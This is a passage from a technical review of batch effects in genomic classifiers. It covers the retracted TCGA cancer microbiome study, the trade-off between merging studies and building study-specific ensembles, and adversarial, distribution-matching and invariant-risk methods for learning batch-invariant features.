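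This is good evidence that the raw counts already contained information about cancer type. It is weaker evidence that the normalisation was harmless, because an analysis of a single centre can't reveal false differences between centres. Sepich-Poore and colleagues accept that cancer types were unevenly spread over centres and hospitals, so correcting for these variables could in theory have indirectly added information about cancer type to the data. They consider the practical effect minimal because classifiers performed equally well on raw and normalised data.

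Splitting by centre also leaves differences between hospitals in place. Each TCGA source site code covers one cancer type, so a classifier could identify the cancer from bacteria that entered the samples at a hospital, or from other traces of the hospital's handling, in both raw and normalised data. Holding out whole source sites, as Chowdhury and Kamal did for gene expression, would be a more direct test.

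Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in their database, and removing every affected genus did not noticeably change the classifiers. They attribute the lower recount to a human reference genome that did not exist in 2020, which answers the charge that they had ignored an available tool. When they applied that reference themselves, microbial counts fell by a factor of 24.6 on average. Reads that match a more complete human genome are probably human, so the original counts were still far too high.

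Their strongest positive evidence is a new analysis that used several human references, a cleaned database and only well-covered species, nearly all with a known link to humans. After correction with ConQuR, classifiers for 24 cancer types had an AUC of 0.95 on tumours and 0.92 on blood, averaged over all pairs of cancer types. Human reads are less likely to explain these figures than the original ones, but differences between hospitals still might.

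### The retraction and the argument over zeros

*Nature* retracted the original paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. The notice cites expert review of both the criticism and the reply, and states that some conclusions "are no longer supported" (reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article*, 2024). Rob Knight, who led the work, said the retraction was warranted but maintained that the major conclusions are true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

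Austin and Korem (2025), who co-wrote the defence, argue in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* that an empty feature can become informative without any leak of the label. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so analysts replace each zero with a small number before scaling the sample. If they use half a read and divide by the sample's total, a missing genus has a value of 5 per million in a sample with 100,000 microbial reads and 0.5 per million in a sample with a million. If the totals differ between two cancers, the missing genus will appear to differ too.

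Austin and Korem used a similar transformation that processes each sample separately and does not use labels. It produced class-related values for three of the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues highlighted, including the shrimp virus. For one of the three, the raw data already differed between cancers. Austin and Korem stress that this result does not validate the original study, and that nobody should read the transformed values as evidence about the microbe itself.

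Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, calls this a straw man, since the critics had documented two specific errors and never claimed that such values alone invalidate a study. However, the 2023 paper did conclude from its test on empty data that the signals must be artefacts of the normalisation. Austin and Korem's counterexample weakens that conclusion because the normalised values could reflect the rest of the sample, but it does not show that they reflect cancer. They could reflect the total number of reads, for example, which can depend on the sequencing centre or on how many human reads the software mistook for bacteria.

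Later work supports the criticism of the counts. The critics' group recounted 5,734 TCGA samples in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* and found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. Other researchers had used the same data to predict survival and drug response. After the *Nature* retraction, they repeated their analysis with an updated pipeline, could not reproduce their results, and retracted their paper too (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, *Retraction Note*).

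## Training on several studies by merging or by ensembles

Besides correcting the measurements for batch effects, researchers with several studies of the same disease can change how they train. They can merge the studies and fit one model to all the samples, or they can fit a separate model to each study and average the predictions to form a study-specific ensemble. Each model in the ensemble is trained on only one study, so it cannot use differences between studies as a shortcut, but it has less data to learn from than a model fit to the merged data.

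### The two procedures

Merging and ensembles both start from several studies that measured the same features and recorded the same outcome. To merge the studies, the analyst combines their tables and fits one model to all the rows, usually without recording which study each row came from.

To build an ensemble, the analyst

1. fits a model to each study separately,
2. gives each model a weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and
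3. calculates every model's prediction for a new sample and takes the weighted average.

For K studies, the prediction for a sample x is

prediction(x) = w<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + w<sub>K</sub>f<sub>K</sub>(x)

where f<sub>k</sub> is the model from study k and w<sub>k</sub> is its weight. If three models give a patient a 90%, 60% and 30% probability of disease, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ensemble's prediction is 69%. The analyst can also train several algorithms on each study and give each of the resulting models its own weight.

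### Weights that reward transfer

*Training replicable predictors in multiple studies* (Patil and Parmigiani, 2018) proposes giving more weight to models that predict well in the other training studies. *Robustifying genomic classifiers to batch effects via ensemble learning* (Zhang, Johnson and Parmigiani, 2019) groups the weighting schemes as follows.

| Weights | How the analyst calculates them | Which models count for more |
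|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Each study's share of the training samples | Models from large studies, whether or not they transfer |
| Cross-study | Each model's performance on the other training studies | Models that transfer well |
| Stacking | A regression of the diagnoses on all the models' predictions, with no negative weights allowed | Models that together best fit all the training samples |

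The invented cross-study matrix from earlier shows how cross-study weights work. The models from studies A and B each had an average AUC of 0.79 on the other two studies, and the model from study C had an average of 0.61. If we make each model's weight proportional to how far its average AUC exceeds 0.5, the models from A and B get 42% each and the model from C gets 16%. If C had supplied half of the samples, sample-size weights would have given its model 50%.

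Stacking also uses each model's predictions for its own training samples, which are usually more accurate than its predictions for new samples. These predictions make up about a tenth of the evidence for each model when there are ten studies, but about half when there are two.

Patil and Parmigiani compared ensembles with merging and with meta-analysis, which averages the estimated effect of each gene instead of the predictions. In their simulations, merging did better when the studies were alike, and ensembles did better once they differed enough.

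### What an ensemble does to a shortcut

Suppose the two unbalanced batches in the 200-sample example, where no gene is related to the disease, are two studies. A model trained on the merged data can use the differences between the studies as a shortcut. Its AUC can then reach 0.80 in random cross-validation, but is 0.5 in a new study.

A model trained on only one study cannot use those differences, so an ensemble of the two single-study models has an AUC of about 0.5 everywhere, which is correct here.

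Stacking can reintroduce the batch shortcut. A model trained on one study gives some weight to most genes by chance, so batch differences in those genes may raise its scores in whichever study has more cases. A regression on the pooled samples then gives that model more weight, even if it cannot rank patients within either study. Giving each study its own intercept in the regression prevents this, as does basing the models' weights on their AUC within each study.

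Under both strategies, a model can still rely on batches within a study, such as its hospitals and plates. Cross-study weights offer some protection because such a model will probably do badly in the other studies, as study C's did. But if the studies share a flaw, such as a bowel cleanse given only to patients, a model that detects the cleanse will still receive a high weight.

When each study contains only cases or only controls, an ensemble of per-study classifiers is impossible because no study has both classes to train on. Merging the studies still produces a classifier, but it may only distinguish one study from another.

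### The trade-off in estimating an average

Avoiding the shortcut has a cost, which is easiest to see when the task is to estimate an average. Suppose two studies measure one gene in 20 and 180 people, and we want to know the gene's average level in people generally. Levels vary between people in the same study with a variance of 1. The true averages of the studies also vary around the general average, with a variance of τ², because studies differ in their patients and laboratories. The measured average of n people in one study then has a variance of

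τ² + 1/n

Recruiting more people reduces 1/n but not τ². If we give the small study the weight w and the large one the weight 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is

w²(τ² + 1/20) + (1 − w)²(τ² + 1/180)

Merging counts every person equally, so w is 0.1. An ensemble with equal weights counts every study equally, so w is 0.5.

variance with merging = 0.005 + 0.82τ²

variance with equal weights = 0.0139 + 0.5τ²

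Merging has a smaller first term than the ensemble because it makes full use of all 200 people, but a larger second term because 90% of its estimate depends on one study, which may be unusual. The two variances are equal when 0.32τ² = 0.0089, so the ensemble is better once τ² exceeds about 0.028. At that point the studies' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.17, one sixth of the standard deviation between people, so a fairly small difference between studies is enough to favour the ensemble in this example.

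| Between-study variance τ² | Variance, merging | Variance, equal weights | Variance, best weights | Best weight for the small study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 21% |
| 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.064 | 0.062 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.825 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 49% |

The best weights are proportional to 1/(τ² + 1/n). They equal the merging weights when the studies do not differ and approach equal weights as the differences grow. An analyst who knew τ² could use them, but two studies provide very little information about τ².

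The crossing point for any two studies of unequal size is the average of their values of 1/n, so the ensemble is more likely to be the better choice when the studies are larger. If the studies are the same size, merging and equal weighting give the same estimate of an average. They can give different results in a regression, because a merged regression depends more on studies in which the features vary widely.

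### The transition point for regression

Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019), in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning*, extended this comparison to linear regression with many features. Their model for study k is

Y<sub>k</sub> = X<sub>k</sub>β + Z<sub>k</sub>γ<sub>k</sub> + ε<sub>k</sub>

Y holds the outcomes, X the features, and β the average effect of each feature across studies. Z contains the features whose effects vary across studies, γ<sub>k</sub> holds study k's deviations from the average effects, and ε is noise. The team measures heterogeneity as the sum of the variances of these deviations, divided by the number of features.

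They prove that least squares regression has a transition point in heterogeneity. Below it, merging has the lower expected squared error in a new study, and above it the ensemble does. The proof of a single transition point assumes that all the varying effects have the same variance. If their variances differ, there is a range of heterogeneity in which either strategy may have the lower expected error. For a model with only an intercept, the theorem gives the 0.028 derived above.

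The formula becomes simple when there are many studies of n people each and only one feature:

transition point = noise variance / ((n − 2) × variance of the feature)

If both variances are 1 and each study has 52 people, the transition point is 0.02, so the ensemble is better when the standard deviation of the feature's effect across studies is above 0.14.

In this model, the shortcut in the 200-sample example is a difference in intercepts. If one study has more cases for reasons unrelated to the genes, a merged regression attributes the excess to whichever genes have high readings in that study.

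The theory assumes that the outcome depends linearly on the features, that all studies measure the features on the same scale, and that the deviations are uncorrelated with one another and average to zero. It also assumes that the analyst fixes the ensemble's weights in advance. The best fixed weights are inversely proportional to each model's expected squared error, but calculating them requires the variances, which are hard to estimate.

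Omics data usually have more features than samples, so least squares does not work without a penalty on large weights. Guan and colleagues derive a transition point for ridge regression too, but it depends on the unknown true effects of the features. They also expect merging to eventually outperform the ensemble if researchers keep adding small studies, because the merged table will at some point have more samples than features, while each model in the ensemble will still have too little data.

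The team checked the theory by simulation, using four training studies and four test studies of 40 people each, with gene measurements taken from ovarian cancer datasets. The transition points for least squares and ridge regression matched the formulas, and those for the lasso and a small neural network were similar. Random forests never reached a transition point in the range tested, though they also predicted poorly because the simulated outcomes were linear. When the studies differed greatly, every method did badly and the ensembles were only slightly ahead, since an ensemble can limit the harm from such differences but cannot supply a relationship that the studies do not share.

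Guan and colleagues also predicted women's cholesterol from their gut bacteria and age. The next table gives heterogeneity and the transition points as standard deviations.

| Training data | Test data | Estimated heterogeneity | Transition, least squares | Transition, ridge | Lower error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four parts of a Chinese study | The fifth part | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.05 | Merging |
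| A Chinese and a European study | A third study | 18.3 | 15.2 | 4.4 | Ensemble |

The theory predicted the better strategy in both cases. The first was an easy test because random parts of one study should hardly differ. The second is weak evidence because the team estimated heterogeneity from only two studies and the test data came from just 13 women.

### Studies that differ only in their patients

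One study may recruit older patients than another, while the genes relate to the outcome in the same way in both. Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, show that merging the studies is then better than ensembling. Their proof covers ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty and treats the genes' effects as random draws.

In the simulations, two groups of 1,000 samples had different average feature values, and the number of features ranged from 250 to 6,000. The ensemble's error was 1.06 to 1.62 times that of the merged model. Splitting the samples at random instead of by group gave the same results. The differences between the groups therefore hardly mattered, and the ensemble was less accurate because each of its models was trained on only half the data.

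They found one exception, when the models are fitted without a penalty and the number of features is close to the total number of samples. The merged model can then only just fit the training data exactly, which makes its weights very unstable. Each model in the ensemble has about twice as many features as samples, so it has more freedom in fitting the data and its weights are more stable. A suitable ridge penalty removes the problem, so the exception should rarely matter to an analyst who tunes the model properly.

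Ramchandran and Mukherjee list batch effects among the reasons data fall into groups, but a purely technical batch effect violates their main assumption. If a laboratory's equipment adds one unit to every reading of a gene, the patients' outcomes stay the same, so a given reading no longer corresponds to the same expected outcome in every laboratory. Guan and colleagues' model suits that case better. The 2026 result is most relevant after a successful batch correction, when the remaining differences between studies come mainly from their patients.

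### Ensembles against ComBat in tuberculosis data

Researchers can also correct for batch effects before merging the batches, which makes merging a stronger alternative to ensembles. Zhang and colleagues compared merging after ComBat correction with ensembles of models trained on uncorrected batches.

They first simulated batch effects in a study of African adolescents with latent tuberculosis, some of whom later developed the disease. They drew three batches of 20 people, half of whom had developed it, and used the 1,000 most variable genes. They then changed the average and spread of the readings in each batch. The test set was a separate African study of 399 people, with no simulated batch effects. They repeated the procedure 100 times.

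Without added batch effects, a random forest had an AUC of 0.685 on the test set. Merging after ComBat did better than the ensemble when batch effects were small, but the ensemble did better when they were large. When the batches had the same average readings, the switch came when their variances had changed by a factor of three, meaning that the typical gene's variance was a third of its original value in one batch and three times that value in another. With support vector machines, the two strategies were already about equal at a factor of two. The pattern was similar with 40 people per batch and with five batches.

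The simulation favoured ComBat because its batch effects were generated from the same model that ComBat uses to remove them. Real batch effects may be harder to correct, which would favour ensembles at lower levels of batch effect. Every simulated batch also had equal numbers of both classes, so neither strategy could use batch as a shortcut. The experiment therefore measures how well each strategy copes with distorted readings, and its turning point may not apply to data in which batch and class are confounded.

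The team also classified patients as having active or latent tuberculosis, using real studies from Africa, India and the United States. They trained on two studies and tested on the third, resampling the test patients 100 times. The table shows how often the ensemble had a higher AUC than merging after ComBat. The second column gives the AUC in the training data of a rule that uses only which study a patient came from, calculated from the numbers of cases and controls.

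| Test study | AUC of study alone in training data | Ensemble better, sample-size weights | Ensemble better, cross-study weights | Ensemble better, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.53 | 97% | 91% | 94% |
| India | 0.72 | 84% | 48% | 76% |
| United States | 0.73 | 73% | 85% | 20% |

The ensembles performed better in most of these comparisons. Their advantage was most consistent in the African test, where study and diagnosis were almost unrelated in the training data, so avoiding the study shortcut is probably not the main reason for it. ComBat may have already removed most of that shortcut from the merged data.

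Weighting models by sample size was the most reliable method, although it ignores how well each model predicts in other studies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two training studies are too few for learning good weights. When the models were tested on the American study, stacking gave most of the weight to a model from the African study that worked well in both training studies but poorly in the United States.

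The evidence from these three tests is limited. The Indian study had only 44 people, the African one included only adolescents, and the American one used microarrays while the others used RNA sequencing. The percentages account for chance in the choice of test patients but not in the choice of studies. The comparison also does not show whether an ensemble trained on corrected data would beat both strategies.

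### Weighting single trees and modelling the differences

With random forests, an analyst can weight each study's forest as a whole or weight each tree separately. Ramchandran, Patil and Parmigiani (2020), in *Tree-Weighting for Multi-Study Ensemble Learners*, compared the two on 15 ovarian cancer datasets and found that weighting the trees improved predictions. Zhang and colleagues think this could help with batch effects, since a single tree uses fewer genes than a forest and is more likely to avoid the affected ones. But estimating hundreds of weights from a few studies also increases the risk of overfitting.

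Other methods fall between merging and ensembles. The R package *studyStrap* includes one called the study strap, which resamples people from the real studies to create artificial studies and trains a model on each. The result is an ordinary ensemble if each artificial study draws on a single real study, and close to merging if each draws on all the real studies in proportion to their size.

The package can also give more weight to studies whose features resemble those of the new data. *Multi-study R-learner for estimating heterogeneous treatment effects across studies* uses a related idea to estimate how much a treatment helps different patients. It weights each study's treatment effect by the probability that a person with the patient's characteristics belongs to that study. Such weights make sense when the characteristics are age or blood pressure. They are riskier with omics data, because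 a sample may resemble a training study only in its batch signature, and the weights would then depend on the laboratory.

Recent tree-based methods are designed to model differences between studies directly. *Multi-Study Causal Forest (MCF)* (2025) does this for treatment effects. *Advancing mixed-effects random forests for predictions based on multi-cohort data* (2026) combines a forest with random effects like those in Guan and colleagues' model. In one of its simulations, adding a cohort raised the prediction error of an ordinary linear model from 0.91 to 0.97, while the new method had an error of about 0.65 with the same added data. Extra data can therefore make a merged model worse if the model ignores where the data came from. Neither paper shows that its method removes batch shortcuts from a classifier with thousands of genes. Guan and colleagues caution that standard mixed-effects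 models are unsuitable for that many features, although penalized versions exist.

### Choosing a strategy

Merging is the better starting point when the studies are small, used similar methods and have similar shares of cases. It has also worked well when many cohorts were available, as in the gut microbiome studies of colorectal cancer. An ensemble is safer when the share of cases differs widely between studies, provided each study has enough cases and controls to train a useful model and did not process the two groups in separate batches.

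Balancing the classes within each study can make merging safer. In the 200-sample example, the analyst could give the 20 controls in the first study and the 20 cases in the second four times the weight of the other samples. Cases and controls would then have equal total weight in each study, so study would no longer predict the diagnosis. Each study would provide about as much information for comparing a gene's average level between the classes as 64 people divided equally between them. The same limit applies to an ensemble, because its models are also trained on only 20 people in the smaller class.

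The choice also depends on where the classifier will be used. Parmigiani (2022) distinguishes generalist training, for a new study, from specialist training, for one of the studies already in the collection. A hospital that contributed a large training study may do best with a model that gives its own patients extra weight, even if that model would do worse elsewhere.

Analysts with enough studies can compare merging with ensembles by leaving out one study at a time. Each time, they train a merged model and an ensemble on the remaining studies, calculate the ensemble's weights from those studies alone, and compare the two scores on the held-out study. With only three or four studies, this comparison will rarely be decisive, and the numbers of cases and controls in each study are a better guide.

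## Adversarial and domain-invariant training

Adversarial training is a third way to learn from several studies, besides plain merging and ensembles. It merges the data but penalises a neural network if its internal features reveal which batch a sample came from. The aim is a domain-invariant representation, in which the learned features have the same distribution in every batch. A "domain" in machine learning is a source of data, such as a hospital or a study.

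### An encoder and two predictors

The method uses three networks. An encoder turns a sample's thousands of measurements into perhaps 50 or 100 numbers, called features. A label predictor uses these features to predict the diagnosis, and a batch predictor, often called the adversary, uses the same features to predict the batch. Each predictor has a loss, a number that is high when its predictions are poor.

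Training adjusts the batch predictor to minimise the batch loss. It adjusts the encoder and the label predictor to minimise a combined loss:

combined loss = label loss − λ × batch loss

Because of the minus sign, the combined loss falls when the batch becomes harder to predict. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The encoder calculates features for a small group of samples from several batches.
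2. The two predictors use the features to predict diagnosis and batch, and the program calculates both losses.
3. The program changes each predictor's weights slightly to lower that predictor's own loss.
4. It changes the encoder's weights to lower the label loss and raise the batch loss.

Only the label loss requires a diagnosis, so the training data can include undiagnosed samples from the hospital that will use the classifier. Without these samples, the encoder learns to suppress only the differences between the training batches, and the new hospital's signature may be quite different.

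### Gradient reversal and its weight

Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how the loss would change if a weight changed slightly. Ganin and Lempitsky found a simple way to carry out the fourth step, described in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). They placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the batch predictor. The layer passes the features forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back:

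forward: R(z) = z

backward: gradient for the encoder = −λ × gradient from the batch predictor

Without gradient reversal, training would make the features differ more between batches, because that lowers the batch loss. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes training as ending at a saddle point, where no small change to the encoder or the batch predictor improves that network's own loss.

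The weight λ determines how training trades off the two losses when they conflict. Suppose a small increase in the encoder's weight on one gene would lower the label loss by 3 units and the batch loss by 5. The combined loss would change by −3 + 5λ. This is −2 at λ = 0.2, so training increases the gene's weight, but +2 at λ = 1, so training reduces it. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. If λ is very large, the encoder may produce the same features for every sample, which removes all information about the batch but also all information useful for diagnosis.

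The analyst has to choose λ because it is not learned during training. As with other penalties, random-split cross-validation tends to favour values that are too small, so holding out whole batches is better.

Training can also be unstable. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on synthetic speech, notes that one outlying sample can produce a very large gradient, so researchers cap the gradient's size. The gradient can also vanish, according to the survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019). If the batch predictor already identifies every sample's batch with near certainty, small changes in the features hardly affect its loss, so the encoder learns almost nothing from it.

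### The adversarial deconfounding autoencoder

Dincer, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *Adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for learning robust gene expression embeddings*, applied this idea to gene expression. They replaced the label predictor with a decoder, which reconstructs the original profile from the features. An encoder and decoder trained together in this way form an autoencoder, and the features are called an embedding. The loss is

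reconstruction error − λ × confounder loss

where the reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original and reconstructed profiles. Because this loss needs no diagnoses, the method can learn from large collections with incomplete clinical records. The team set λ to 1. Instead of a reversal layer, they used alternating updates, holding the adversary fixed while they trained the autoencoder and then the reverse.

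When the team trained an ordinary autoencoder on the two largest of their breast cancer datasets, 78% of the features in its embedding were significantly correlated with the dataset a sample came from. This suggested that a correction might help, and they then tested the adversarial version on two collections.

| | Breast cancer | Glioma, a brain tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,139 from five microarray studies | 672 from TCGA |
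| Genes | 13,018, combined into 1,000 clusters | 20,502, combined into 500 clusters |
| Features in the embedding | 100 | 50 |
| Confounder | Study | Sex or age, in separate experiments |
| Target of prediction | Oestrogen receptor status, tumour grade | Lower-grade glioma or glioblastoma |
| Transfer test | Four studies to the fifth | One sex to the other, typical ages to extreme ages, and the reverse of each |

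The team trained simple linear models on each embedding. For comparison, they trained ordinary autoencoders on uncorrected data and on data corrected by ComBat or by two simpler methods. On held-out samples from the four breast cancer training studies, the adversarial embedding was slightly better than the others for receptor status but worse for tumour grade. On the fifth study it was the best for both. It also did best in transfer from either sex to the other. In both age tests it beat the ordinary autoencoder trained on uncorrected data, which was the only comparison because the other correction methods cannot handle a continuous confounder.

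The method did slightly worse within the training studies and better outside them, as we would expect if it had removed a study shortcut. But the breast cancer result depends on a single left-out study. The ten repeated training runs show how much the result varies with the random starting point, but not how much it would vary between studies. In the sex experiments, the autoencoder was also trained on the test patients' expression profiles. Since every competing method included an autoencoder, the experiments do not show whether a simple classifier trained directly on corrected gene levels would have done as well.

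Dayton (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Neural Networks Effectively Remove Nonlinear Batch Effects from Gene-Expression Data*, used an adversary to correct the expression values themselves, and used the same program to remove the signal of cancer type from a dataset of many cancers. Adversarial training will remove whatever signal the analyst labels as the confounder, so when batch and diagnosis are completely confounded, removing the batch signal also removes the signal of diagnosis.

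Other researchers have since built similar models. *scPER* uses Dincer and colleagues' method to keep batch and tissue differences out of the reference profiles it uses to estimate which cells a tumour contains. *Novel multi-omics deconfounding variational autoencoders can obtain meaningful disease subtyping* extends the method to several kinds of molecular data. CODE-AE (Xie, 2021) separates the biological signals that cell lines and patients share from the confounders in each, so that drug responses in cell lines can help predict patients' responses.

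### Distribution matching and batch-conditioned autoencoders

Distribution matching replaces the batch predictor with a direct measure of how much the features differ between batches:

combined loss = label loss + λ × distance between the batches' feature distributions

The maximum mean discrepancy is a common measure of how much feature distributions differ between batches. Its simplest form compares the average of each feature, and richer forms also detect differences in spread and shape. DEBIAS-M similarly penalises differences between average microbiome profiles. Matching distributions in this way avoids the instability of training two opposed networks, but the analyst has to choose a distance that can detect the batch effect. *scACT*, a method for single-cell data, instead penalises the mutual information between batch and features, which is zero only if the features contain no information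 about the batch. It cannot calculate this quantity exactly, so it minimises an upper bound.

A batch-conditioned autoencoder gives the batch label to the decoder. The decoder can then add the batch effects back when it reconstructs a profile, so the embedding does not need to contain them, although it still may. MOBER, the method in *Biologically relevant integration of transcriptomics profiles from cancer cell lines*, therefore combines a conditioned decoder with an adversary that predicts whether a profile came from a cell line, a tumour grown in an animal or a patient's tumour. MOBER's encoder needs only the expression profile, so it can process a sample from a new source, though it may not remove that source's signature.

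### The limit when case shares differ

Making features independent of batch can destroy the disease signal. Take the two batches of 100 from earlier, with 80% cases in one and 20% in the other, and suppose a single gene separates cases from controls perfectly. A classifier that uses this gene makes no errors, so it labels 80% of the first batch and 20% of the second as cases.

If the features have the same distribution in both batches, any classifier that uses only those features must flag the same share of each batch. Call that share q. In the first batch, where 80% are cases, the error rate is at least the difference between 0.8 and q. In the second, it is at least the difference between q and 0.2. Whatever the value of q,

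error in batch 1 + error in batch 2 ≥ 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

Average accuracy therefore cannot exceed 70%. The same argument gives the limit for other proportions of cases.

| Case shares in the two batches | Lowest possible sum of error rates | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.2 | 90% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.6 | 70% |
| 100% and 0% | 1.0 | 50% |

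Even 70% accuracy is possible only if the encoder treats the batches differently. With q at 50%, it would have to make 30 cases in the first batch look like controls and 30 controls in the second look like cases. An encoder that uses only the disease gene cannot do this. Any features it produces with the same distribution in both batches are unrelated to the disease, so the average accuracy is 50%.

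In practice λ is finite, and training rarely makes the features completely independent of batch. If the flagged shares can still differ by 0.2, for example, the minimum sum of the errors falls to 0.4. The limit is also low when case shares are similar, so it does not contradict the report by Dincer and colleagues that their glioma embedding transferred between the sexes despite different subtype shares.

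Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general bound:

sum of the two error rates ≥ ½ × (d<sub>label</sub> − d<sub>feature</sub>)²

Here d<sub>label</sub> is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two batches' class shares, and d<sub>feature</sub> is the same distance between their feature distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies whenever d<sub>label</sub> is at least as large as d<sub>feature</sub>, even if each batch has its own encoder. If cases make up 80% of one batch and 20% of the other, and the feature distributions are identical, the bound is about 0.14, much weaker than the 0.6 from the simple argument. Zhao and colleagues say their bound is not necessarily the tightest.

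They also show that matching can fail even when the hospitals have equal shares of cases. Suppose a gene's readings run from −1 to 0 in one hospital, where the upper half are cases, and from 1 to 2 in another, where the lower half are cases. A rule that calls everyone between −0.5 and 1.5 a case is perfect in both. An encoder could match the distributions by adding 1 to the first hospital's readings and subtracting 1 from the second's, so that both run from 0 to 1. But high values now indicate a case in the first hospital and a control in the second. Any rule that classifies a value correctly in one hospital misclassifies it in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

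The team also trained adversarial networks to recognise handwritten and photographed digits in one collection and tested them on another with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the second collection rose quickly within ten rounds of training and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the first kept rising. This fits the theory, although recognising ten digits is only loosely analogous to making a diagnosis.

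An analyst may not notice such a failure. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) explains that the error in a new domain depends partly on how well the best single classifier could do in both domains with the learned features. Nobody can calculate this without labels from the new domain. The training error and the difference between batches can therefore both be small while the classifier fails at a new hospital.

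### Matching within each class

The limit disappears if the features only have to match among people with the same diagnosis, so that cases in the first batch resemble cases in the second, and controls resemble controls. The perfect disease gene meets this condition because its distribution in each class is the same in both batches. The classifier can then flag 80% of one batch and 20% of the other. Matching within classes also rules out the reversed labels in Zhao and colleagues' example.

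*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that match overall distributions while minimising the training error "fundamentally flawed" when class shares differ. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) reports the related criticism that a single batch predictor aligns the overall distributions but ignores the clusters within them. An analyst can train one batch predictor on cases and another on controls, or give a single predictor the diagnosis as an input. Weighting the samples so that cases and controls count equally in every batch also removes the 70% limit, but does not by itself prevent reversed labels.

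All these approaches need the batch and diagnosis of every sample they match, and both classes in every batch. Under complete confounding there is nothing to match. A new hospital's samples have no diagnoses, so the analyst has to estimate them, or at least the share of cases. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of controls at every hospital. If it flags 26% of the new hospital's samples, the share of cases p must satisfy 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p is 20%. But this calculation assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same at the new hospital, and they may not be.

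Matching within classes can also remove real biology, such as markers of severe disease when one hospital treats sicker patients than the others.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, allows the features to have different distributions in different batches. It looks for features with which one predictor is the best possible in every batch. The usual version adds up the following quantity over all batches:

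label loss in the batch + λ × (slope of that loss when all scores are scaled up or down)²

A slope of zero means that stretching or shrinking the scores slightly would not improve the predictions in that batch. The perfect disease gene meets this requirement whatever the proportion of cases in each batch, so the 70% limit does not apply.

Unfortunately, a predictor that can use only the batch signature also meets this requirement. It does best by giving everyone in the first batch an 80% probability of disease and everyone in the second a 20% probability. These are the best predictions the signature allows in each batch, so the penalty is zero. An imperfect disease gene, however, can violate the requirement, because the same reading can imply different probabilities of disease in different batches. A reading that is equally common among cases and controls implies an 80% probability in the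 first batch and 20% in the second.

Giving cases and controls equal total weight within each batch solves both problems, because all these probabilities become 50%. The method is better suited to shortcuts that change direction. For instance, two hospitals might each put cases and controls on separate plates, and plate effects might raise a gene's measured level in cases at one hospital and lower it in cases at the other. The best way to use that gene would then differ between the hospitals.

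### When the batch predictor fails

Neither a batch predictor's failure nor overlap between studies in two-dimensional plots is conclusive evidence that the batch signature has gone. Researchers often treat the predictor's failure as proof, and Dincer and colleagues relied on both, measuring the failure on validation samples.

The batch predictor may be too simple to detect the batch information left in the features. Suppose a feature is always 0 in one batch and is equally often −1 or +1 in another. Its average is 0 in both, so a logistic regression predicts the batch with an AUC of 0.5. Squaring the feature identifies the batch perfectly, and a later disease classifier that can learn nonlinear relationships could use this difference. The batch predictor may also lag behind the encoder, which keeps changing the features during training, and miss batch information it would have found with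 more time. It can also only test for recorded batches, so features that no longer identify the study may still identify the plate if plates weren't recorded.

A better test is to freeze the encoder, discard the original batch predictor and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict batch from the encoder's features. The analyst should try several types of probe, including nonlinear ones, and train them to convergence within each class, as in the earlier batch-prediction checks. The probe's training and test samples should both be new to the encoder, since the encoder may have made batch hard to predict only in the samples it was trained on.

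If a probe can predict batch from the learned features, a batch signature remains, though the disease classifier may not use it. Chance-level performance by the probe is stronger evidence that the signature is gone than the original adversary's failure, but a more powerful probe might still detect it. The classifier's accuracy on held-out batches matters more than either probe result.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

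Researchers are still developing adversarial methods such as *USADAE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which uses an adversarial autoencoder to separate hidden covariates, including unrecorded ones, in RNA data. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared adversarial training with both plain training and a simple correction on the same disease while holding out whole hospitals. The closest evidence comes from comparing *DAGIP* with a much simpler correction on cell-free DNA, and it gives little reason to expect a large advantage from adversarial training.

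Single-cell foundation models also need comparing with simple methods, because a model pretrained on millions of cells can do worse than a baseline that takes minutes to compute. In Kendiukhov's comparison, Geneformer's internal gene links predicted the effects of silencing a gene with an AUC of 0.70, and ordinary correlations between genes did just as well. A gene's average level, its variance and how often it goes undetected each did better, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.88. A model that combined these three statistics reached 0.895, and adding Geneformer's links did not improve it. These tests concern gene regulation, so they do not show how the models handle batch effects or disease.

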